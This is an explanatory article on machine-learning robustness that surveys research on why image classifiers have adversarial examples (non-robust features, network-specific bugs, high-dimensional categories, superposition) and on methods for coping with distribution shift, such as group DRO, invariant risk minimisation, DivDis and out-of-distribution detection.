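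On this view, any classifier that sometimes errs will have adversarial examples, whatever rule it has learned. But real pictures don't follow independent bell curves, and the theorem only limits how far away the errors can be. Ilyas and colleagues point out that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. In their own experiments, a network trained to resist attacks made about twice as many errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures as an ordinary network, yet it was far harder to mislead. The errors of ordinary networks must therefore be much closer to real pictures than the geometry requires.

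A related explanation links adversarial examples to errors on random noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value makes a classifier err 1% of the time, and the boundary between two answers is roughly flat, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, while the noise typically has a length of 5.5. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept the connection but object that it doesn't explain why the classifier errs on noisy pictures.

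Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that the boundary between two categories can tilt along directions in which the pictures hardly vary, until it passes close to them. They regarded this as overfitting, in which the network adapts to chance features of its training set. If so, the patterns in adversarial changes should be useless for classifying new pictures.

### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment that tests this prediction. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, adjusted to have an average of zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is *robust* if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can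 reverse it with a small perturbation. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM in 2019 that a floppy ear still indicates a dog after a small change to each pixel, but an attacker can easily hide or replace a very faint pattern that indicates the category.

They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target category and used projected gradient descent to find a small change that made the network give that answer. The length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) was at most 0.5, or about two grey levels per value if spread evenly. They then labelled the altered picture with the target category, so a picture that plainly shows a bird might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

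In one set the target was random, and in the other it was always the next category in the list, so every bird became a "cat" and every deer a "dog". The experiment was also repeated on a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (nine categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
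| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The two new networks also scored 55% and 44% on the replicated CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues built, so they had not merely adapted to the original test images.

The last row is the most informative because the visible animal also predicts the label in that training set, where every picture of a bird is labeled "cat". A network could fit this data using either the visible animal or the faint pattern added by the attack, and testing it on ordinary pictures shows which one it learned. A network that used only the visible animal would call ordinary birds cats and score close to zero. The new network gave the correct answer, which agrees with the faint pattern, on 43.7% of the test pictures, and gave the label that training had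 paired with the visible animal on only 16.2%.

The new network's accuracy on ordinary pictures suggests that the attack changed patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures and predict their labels. If the attack had exploited only a quirk of the first network, what the new network learned would not have helped it classify ordinary pictures. The patterns are real regularities of the dataset, although nobody intended a classifier to use them.

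A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues made the same kind of set using a network trained on attacked pictures, a method called *adversarial training*. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answer, so the altered pictures should contain few faint patterns for the target category. A new network trained on this set with next-category labels got only 5.8% of ordinary pictures right and followed the visible rule on 65.5%.

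### Objections to the relabelling experiment

A weakness of the random-target set is that even a slight trace of the target's ordinary, visible features could help the new network, because the visible animal is unrelated to the label. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in this version of the experiment. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had designed the next-category set to prevent this. In that set, the visible features point firmly to the wrong answer, so a slight trace of the target's features could not outweigh them.

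Eric Wallace, another commentator, showed that networks can learn from wrongly labelled data in many other ways too, which suggests that the new network may just copy the old one's associations. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the new network copies something, but argue that it must be useful, because copying an association that didn't help with ordinary pictures would not produce a good test score. Suppose a mediocre network labels a picture of a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A new network trained on such labels would also learn to associate green with frogs, and would then recognise some real frogs. The effect also appears when the new network has a different architecture, so it doesn't depend on copying the old network's parameters.

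*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether these patterns are useful in general. Ilyas and colleagues showed that they help networks trained as classifiers on these datasets. That is enough to explain why such classifiers learn them, but it doesn't show that they would help with another task or dataset.

### Same training method, different pictures

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they started from a different, randomly chosen picture and changed it until it produced nearly the same values as the original in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. The new picture contained mainly the features that this robust network used, and they gave it the original picture's label. As a control, they built another set in the same way with an ordinary network.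 They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

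The middle two rows differ only in which network rebuilt the pictures, yet just one set of pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. So ordinary training doesn't lead to severe vulnerability on every dataset.

Oscar Deniz, a computer scientist at the University of Castilla-La Mancha, took the opposite view in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the problem lies in current forms of machine learning, not in the data. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. People look at the same photographs and are much harder to fool, so the data can't be the whole cause. Engstrom and colleagues agree in their reply, saying they never claimed that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. A faint pattern in the data makes a network vulnerable only if that network can detect the pattern and learns in training to rely on it.

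Non-robust features may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same faint patterns, a change that reverses those patterns will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-category set made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled ordinarily trained versions of the architectures that learned most from this set.

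### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents adversarial examples to which this explanation doesn't apply. Nakkiran trained a target network on CIFAR-10, and ten more networks with the same design but different random starting values. His attack changes a picture to push the target network towards a wrong answer while keeping the other ten on the correct one. This rules out any change that would mislead networks in general, and leaves changes that mislead only the target.

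He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next category as the label. The table compares his attack with ordinary projected gradient descent. Both could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelling and retraining: correct answers on ordinary pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
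| After relabelling and retraining: answers that follow the visible rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His attack misled the target network almost every time, but the changes rarely fooled a new network, which also learned nothing useful from them. The same pictures can therefore be turned into adversarial examples that use regularities of the dataset or into ones that exploit the peculiarities of one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the latter kind "adversarial bugs".

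The first column also shows that networks don't always prefer the faint pattern. With this attack, the retrained network followed the visible rule more often, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with a smaller budget, measured differently. The network still followed the faint pattern 23.7% of the time, well above chance.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples. Their claim was that useful non-robust features cause some of the vulnerability, and those features would remain even if every peculiarity of a network were repaired. They also took the result as further evidence about transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the changes that failed to transfer. Their reply seems right, but in making it they give up the broad reading of their title.

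Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which a robust rule is obvious. Every picture is either all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The values in each picture run from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every value. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to learn a rule that gives different answers for nearly identical pictures. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

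His other objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For any robust feature, one can invent another that gives the same number on every real picture but a very different number after a tiny change to the picture. Ilyas and colleagues' definition counts this invented feature as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has such features. The construction resembles Goodman's "grue". Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition is too broad, but point out that invented features could not explain the relabelling experiment. Such features predict the label only because they contain a robust feature, and in the next-category set the robust features have the wrong labels.

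### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also use geometry, but they measure the network's categories instead of the space of pictures. They define a category's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with random noise and adjust the pixel values along the gradient until the network's confidence exceeds 90%.

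They estimate the size of this set by its *participation ratio*. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the estimated dimension is 3. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, and about 10 for the real photographs in a category. Another method, which uses the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The images from the ordinary network's manifolds look like noise to people.

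Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread over so many dimensions must come close to every picture. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid of d dimensions at a random place in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a squared amount that averages 1/6. The second term is what remains if the ellipsoid isn't wide enough to reach the point in the other directions.

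With D = 3,072 and d = 10, the first term is about 510, but with d = 3,060 it is only 2. In the paper's example, the total falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that spans every dimension. For the radii of that last ellipsoid, the formula gives only about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Even so, the toy model's distances remain larger than an attacker can cover. An attacker who may change every value by up to 8 grey levels, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, can cover a squared distance of at most about 3.

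Real networks can be closer. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an ordinary one with a robust accuracy of zero to highly robust ones above 70%. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and noise had to change more before the networks classified it confidently. The average squared distance from noise was about 600 for the manifolds with the lowest participation ratios and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Starting from photographs instead gave slightly shorter distances and a similar ranking. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. A few of their categories had much lower ratios, such as deer at 80, and some samples from these categories looked like the animal. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

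They also tested CLIP, using the similarity score between an image and a caption instead of confidence. At full resolution, the images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave nearly the same result, so the size of the set had little to do with what the caption meant. But the researchers required a similarity of 0.6, and ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 with a vague caption, so a typical photograph of a bedroom would not belong to CLIP's "bedroom" set.

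### What the correlation leaves open

The comparison of 18 networks can't show that a large manifold causes vulnerability, because nobody changed the manifold's size directly. Adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and shrink the manifold as a side effect. Manifold size and robustness are also only loosely related. In one network with a robust accuracy of 43%, participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

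The measurements of distance and dimension are not independent either. Every sample starts as noise, which varies equally in all directions, and the search stops as soon as the network reaches 90% confidence. If that takes only a small change, the samples keep nearly all the spread of the noise. A million samples of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the ordinary network's score. So the high score may mostly reflect how little the noise has to change before the network classifies it as a cat.

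The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures for photographs describe the pictures in a dataset, while the network's figures describe every image it would accept. People also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures, which the dataset leaves out. "Dimension" here refers to the participation ratio, which measures how evenly the sampled images spread. In the strict sense, every network's manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because if a network assigns a picture 95% confidence, a slight enough change to any pixel value leaves the confidence above 90%.

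These objections do not undermine the finding that networks confidently assign noise to ordinary categories, and that robust networks do so less readily. The claim that adversarial examples will persist until the manifolds shrink is a reasonable hypothesis, and an experiment that directly changed the manifolds' size could test it.

### More features than dimensions

Work on *superposition* includes experiments of that more direct kind. A network layer holds a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. With 512 numbers, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if the directions overlap a little, which works well when few features are active at once. A ResNet-18, for example, chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 categories from a layer of 512 numbers.

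The overlaps cause interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, then the value that the network reads for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

On ordinary pictures, most aᵢ are zero and the sum stays small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 raises the reading for "dog" by 0.5, although none of them has anything to do with dogs. Small effects add up here as they do in the linear explanation, but this account also gives a reason why the changes look meaningless to people.

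Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making features active less frequently led the networks to store more of them, and vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose. Conversely, adversarial training made the networks store fewer features. The relation was not exact, since some arrangements of features were more robust than others with the same amount of superposition.

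They could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they measured it indirectly. They trained *sparse autoencoders* on ResNet-18s with different degrees of robustness. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Attacks with repeated small steps also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the ordinary network from 126 to 351.

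Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for the better reconstruction. But a robust network that has stopped using faint patterns has fewer features to store, which would reduce its superposition. The experiment on the ResNet-18s fits both accounts. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, because an attack activates combinations of useful features, but they didn't test this.

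Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a small linear network that adds up the evidence for each category and picks the largest total. Because they could recalculate the correct answer after any change, they knew which altered inputs caused real errors. They derived the best attack from the directions in the network and compared it with the attacks that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. A close match is expected in a linear network, where the gradient leads to the best attack whether or not the features overlap. The attacks also changed the evidence for categories unrelated to the two being confused, which is more telling because such changes would not help if the directions were at right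 angles.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways, so the overlaps between features match. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in image classifiers, including some with an artificially narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, a more cautious claim than the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper.

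### Which of these are cases of "many answers fit"?

In a weak sense, every adversarial example is a case where many rules fit the data. The network's rule and the intended rule both fit the training pictures but differ on an altered one. A more useful question is whether a robust rule was available to the network and training didn't select it, or whether there was no such rule available.

Non-robust features are another case of the cow-and-camel problem, because more than one rule fits the training data. Suppose each input has one strong value, which is 1 for the first category and −1 for the second, and 1,000 faint values, which are 0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second. The strong value alone is enough to classify every training input correctly, and so are the faint values. After gradient descent from zero, with weights again in proportion to the values, the strong value contributes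 1/11 of the output and the faint values together contribute 10/11. If an attacker lowers every value of an input from the first category by 0.2, the strong value falls only to 0.8, but all the faint values change sign. The output drops from 1 to (0.8 − 10)/11, or about −0.84, so the input is misclassified. A rule that used only the strong value would have classified it correctly, and would have fit the training data just as well.

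In real pictures, the faint patterns may carry information that the visible ones lack. If they do, training for maximum accuracy will favour them, as it favoured the background rule over the slightly less accurate shape rule. This could explain why the adversarially trained network in the table above got 90.8% of ordinary pictures right, against 95.3% for the ordinary network. However, Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning a robust rule can take many more examples than learning an accurate one, so part of the gap might disappear with more data.

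Most of Nakkiran's "bugs" also fit the argument. Networks that differed only in their random starting values almost never shared them, so the data did not determine the answers at those points, and the random seed helped determine them, as it did for D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s. The black and white squares are an exception, because the robust rule did not fit the training data, in which some of the labels were wrong.

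Training never constrained most of the answers that the perceptual manifolds describe. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of noise, so a network trained on it can classify noise as a cat without increasing its training loss.

Superposition and high-dimensional geometry could cause errors even in a network that had learned all the intended features, so collecting better pictures would not remove either problem. A network with too few dimensions for its features may be unable to represent them all separately, and a classifier with a small remaining error rate may have errors near most inputs whichever rule it follows.

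Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such limits matter on CIFAR-10. They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another adversarially. Attacks with a budget of 0.5 reduced the first network's accuracy to zero, while the second still classified 70.9% of the pictures correctly. This architecture could therefore represent a rule that withstood the attacks on about seven pictures in ten, but ordinary training produced a different rule. The failures on the other three in ten might be due to a lack of capacity or data, to the geometry, or to the shortcomings of adversarial training.

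## Methods that prepare a model for changed data

Adversarial training teaches a network that a small change to the pixels should not change the answer, information that the labelled pictures lack. Methods that prepare a model for distribution shift also need added information, because the original data cannot distinguish between two rules that fit them equally well. Developers can record which group or source each picture came from, or collect unlabelled pictures from the new setting. If they can do neither, they can still try to make the system detect unfamiliar inputs and withhold its answer.

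### Labels for groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study misleading backgrounds. They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Each picture has a bird label and a background label, which together define four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, so it hardly affects the average loss.

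*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

min over θ of max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. Pictures from that group then have more influence on the parameters.

In the earlier example, where the background matched the animal in 95% of pictures, ordinary training selected the background rule over a shape rule that was 92% accurate. But the background rule is wrong about every cow on sand, so its accuracy in the worst group is zero. Group DRO therefore selects the shape rule, which is 92% accurate in every group.

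A large network can fit every training picture, which leaves almost no loss in any group for group DRO to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test. When the researchers penalised large parameters much more heavily to prevent a perfect fit, the score rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ordinary training.

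The table shows the results after the researchers tuned each method. "Balanced sampling" means ordinary training that draws equally often from each group. In the MNLI sentence pairs, the misleading cue was a word such as "never", which often appears when the two sentences contradict each other.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
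| | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Balanced sampling produced most of the improvement on both image datasets, so knowing the groups mattered more than the worst-case objective. On MNLI, balanced sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, and only group DRO helped.

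Someone has to suspect the shortcut in advance and label it, and the training data must include some pictures in which the shortcut fails. The original cow-and-camel collection has no cows on sand, so the maximum covers only two groups, and both rules fit both groups. When Lee and colleagues removed the mismatched pictures from Waterbirds and similar datasets, ordinary training, group DRO and a related method sometimes did worse than random guessing on the worst group.

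Some methods don't use group labels in training but still need them to choose settings. One of these, JTT, trains a second time with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. It reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group when researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, but only 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy.

### Labels for environments

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires only a record of the source of each example, such as the camera or hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues call these sources environments. They divide the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. The objective is

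min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier for Φ in every environment e

and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e.

Suppose half of the cow and camel pictures come from one country, where the background matches the animal 97% of the time, and half from another, where it matches 93% of the time. Cows and camels are equally common in both. The background matches in 95% of all the pictures, so ordinary training again produces a classifier that relies on it. But given only a grass background, the best classifier would assign "cow" a probability of 0.97 in the first country and 0.93 in the second, so no single classifier based on background is best in both. Shape is right 92% of the time in both countries, so the same shape-based classifier is best in each. The IRM constraint therefore excludes the background and allows shape.

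*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that the constraint excludes nothing when there is only one environment. Two environments may also be too few. Suppose the lighting also predicts the animal, and is more reliable in the second country, while the background is more reliable in the first. A rule that combines the two cues can be equally reliable in both countries and so satisfy the constraint. The same paper proves, for a simplified model of the data, that such a rule can have a lower loss than the best truly invariant rule, in which case minimizing the objective favors it. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the guarantee for the practical version of IRM requires more environments than there are misleading features. Developers rarely know how many misleading features there are.

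This practical version replaces the hard-to-enforce constraint with a penalty. It fixes w at 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w. The penalty is zero if no slight change to w would reduce the loss in any environment. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* found that with too little data from each environment, the penalty could be close to zero even though the model still relied on misleading features. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), a simplified form of IRM failed because it used a different definition of invariance, even though two environments contained enough information to identify the invariant rules. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) notes that the original theorem covers linear models and depends on conditions about the data and the environments.

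### Comparison with ordinary training

Researchers had tested their methods on different datasets and networks, which made the published results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three procedures for choosing settings. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the state of the art across all the datasets.

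Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that choosing a method's settings is a difficult part of the problem. Choosing them by held-out accuracy can favour a shortcut, as in the 95/92 example. Choosing them with labelled data from the new environment avoids this, but uses information the method was supposed to do without. They therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

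*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests a reason for the disappointing results. Many methods add a penalty to the training loss, and reducing the penalty can increase ordinary errors, which hurts accuracy on both old and new data. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only while keeping the ordinary loss at its minimum, and reports results that support its explanation. This makes sense for choosing between rules that fit equally well, but in the 95/92 example, a strict version would exclude the shape rule because it fits the training pictures slightly less well.

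Oh and colleagues' 2026 study of prostate tissue is narrower than DomainBed but consistent with its result, in that most methods for discouraging shortcuts brought no clear benefit. Researchers are still developing IRM. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), for example, considers cases in which nobody has recorded the environments.

### Learning several rules and choosing one

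The methods described so far return a single rule. Lee and colleagues' method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), instead trains several rules that agree on the labelled data and disagree on unlabelled data from the new setting. A person then labels a few of the new pictures to show which rule is intended.

Suppose the labelled pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled collection contains all four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers. Four rules based only on these two features fit the labels.

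| Picture | Labelled? | Animal | Background | Camel only if both fit | Camel if either fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow | cow | camel |

DivDis uses one network with several final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training lowers every head's loss on the labelled pictures. It also lowers the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on the unlabelled ones:

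Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often the first head answers a while the second answers b, and the sum covers all pairs of answers. The result is zero if knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Two heads that both use the background always agree and score 0.69. Two heads that always disagree get the same score, because each answer still determines the other, so a head can't lower the penalty by reversing another's answers.

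The pair "animal" and "background" scores zero, the best possible value. The last two rules in the table form the next best pair, which scores 0.085. Those two rules also each give one answer three times as often as the other answer, which an optional second penalty discourages. In this small example, DivDis therefore clearly favours the two rules a person would think of, although nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

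DivDis chooses between the heads by having a person label the pictures on which the heads disagree most. If the person labels a single picture of a cow on sand "cow", DivDis selects the animal head. The geographer in the earlier example would give that picture the other label and get the background head. Labeling random pictures is less efficient because the heads agree on half of them. A person can also choose a head without new labels, by comparing heat maps of what each head uses.

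DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds without the mismatched training pictures, using two heads and 16 labels. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. In the task with a digit above a photograph, where ordinary networks had used only the digit, DivDis scored above 75% for recognising the photograph. One label was enough to choose the better head. At the new hospital in the WILDS tumour task, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the next best method that used unlabelled samples.

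DivDis did worse on CelebA. With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, it scored 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for JTT. It is also unclear how many heads to use. In another test, each input combined four small pictures, any of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for the easiest picture was 99.4% accurate, but the best head for the hardest picture was 53.4% accurate, hardly better than guessing. A network trained to use the hardest picture reached 68.7%.

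### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors take a similar approach. They call the problem *model splintering*, which happens when features that always occurred together in training stop doing so. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept safely beyond that point. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because the other signs of death always followed. A police AI trained on that definition would arrest surgeons for heart transplants.

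This example is harder than the cow on sand, which anyone can label. When heart surgery became possible, people had to decide what "death" should mean. Showing people the competing rules helps them decide, but the labels for old cases don't contain the answer. Franklin and colleagues argue that models must therefore keep learning during use.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, released an image benchmark called HappyFaces for a simple version of the task. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written on them and other faces have the word "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include mismatches. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without information about which pictures are mismatched.

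The difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled pictures that are mismatched. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the post that introduced HappyFaces, observes that DivDis tends to work best at about 50%. At a mix rate of 10%, the correct pair of rules agrees on 90% of the pictures, so its mutual information is 0.37 instead of the zero it would have at 50%. The heads can lower the mutual information further by disagreeing about ordinary pictures, which conflicts with the labels. Aligned AI reported 92.5% accuracy at a 10% mix rate for its own, then unpublished, method. Mostly random behaviour can score 75% on this measure, so the useful range is narrower than 0 to 100%.

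Commenters on the post noted that an entrant could crop each picture into a face and a word and train on them separately. Aligned AI considered this cheating because the entrant would be using their own knowledge of the features. One commenter replied that a customer would want a safety product to include such knowledge. The benchmark is also easier than most real tasks because entrants know there are exactly two rules to find.

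### Broader data, augmentation and simulation

A developer can also collect data in which the shortcut fails more often. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, write that performance in new conditions often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more diverse datasets and build in knowledge of the task. But robot flights and test drives are expensive, and each new one tends to improve the model less. A small delivery drone also can't store everything its camera records. Saving only recordings of accidents would miss most of the model's errors, since a reliable drone has few accidents even if its vision system is often wrong.

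*Augmentation* creates new training examples by altering old ones, for example by mirroring a picture or placing an animal on a random background. This trains the model to give the same answer despite the change, so the change must not affect the correct answer. Mirroring is safe for most animal photos, but it puts the heart on the wrong side in a chest X-ray. Augmentation can also have side effects, such as the texture bias that random cropping encourages.

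Simulators and image generators can produce situations that would be dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car. But they vary only what their designers included, and a model can learn to rely on details that exist only in the simulation.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No training set covers every kind of input, so many systems include a detector for unfamiliar ones. The detector scores each input and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The score may be one minus the model's highest softmax probability, or the distance between the input's features and those of the training data. Another method trains a network to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs, then uses its reconstruction error as the score.

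Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves centered at 0 for familiar inputs and 3 for unfamiliar ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold determines how the detector's errors divide between false alarms and misses.

| Threshold | Familiar inputs that raise an alarm | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% |

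The problem is worse when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 camera frames are unfamiliar, a threshold of 2 catches 84 of them but also raises about 2,270 false alarms, so 96% of the alarms are false. A threshold of 3 reduces the false alarms to about 135 but misses half of the unfamiliar frames. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of such detectors, recommends that developers specify the rates of false alarms and missed detections in advance instead of asking for "a robust OOD [out-of-distribution] detector".

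The model's own confidence is a convenient score but can be very misleading. Suppose the linear classifier from the section on perturbations gives an input a total of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Multiplying every input value by ten raises the total to 20 and the probability to more than 99.9999%, even if nothing in the training data was remotely like the new input. The classifier's confidence depends on the input's distance from the boundary between the two answers, not from the training data. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces, so their scores can grow in the same way far from the data. Pixel values can't grow without limit, but Salvatore and colleagues' networks still confidently assigned noise to ordinary categories.

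Detectors can also miss a cow on sand. A network that uses only the background will confidently answer "camel", so a detector based on its confidence will not flag the image. A separate detector may not help either, because cows and sand are both familiar and only the combination is new. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar *feature gap*, in which two objects have very different meanings but similar textures or shapes. They also note a trade-off between detecting subtle differences in meaning and ignoring harmless noise.

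The review cites a comparison of several confidence-based scores. The highest softmax probability did best overall, but no score was best for every dataset and model. In another experiment, 20 detection methods generally did worse when the classifier had been trained on wrong labels. Many could not separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones the classifier had misclassified.

### After the alarm

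An input's familiarity does not determine whether it is dangerous. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A car can drive safely past an animal it has never seen, or misread a common road sign that it failed to learn. The consequences of an error also depend on the situation. Sinha and colleagues point out that a delivery drone is less likely to crash if it fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away than if it misses a nearby tree.

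Abstaining is easiest when someone can take over without hurry. A biologist can look through the camera-trap pictures that a classifier has set aside, though this takes time. A household robot can leave an unfamiliar object alone. But a drone in flight has to do something even when its vision system is unreliable. It might land, but landing on a busy road could be worse than continuing. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to design the detector and the fallback together, and note that the fallback may need other sensors.

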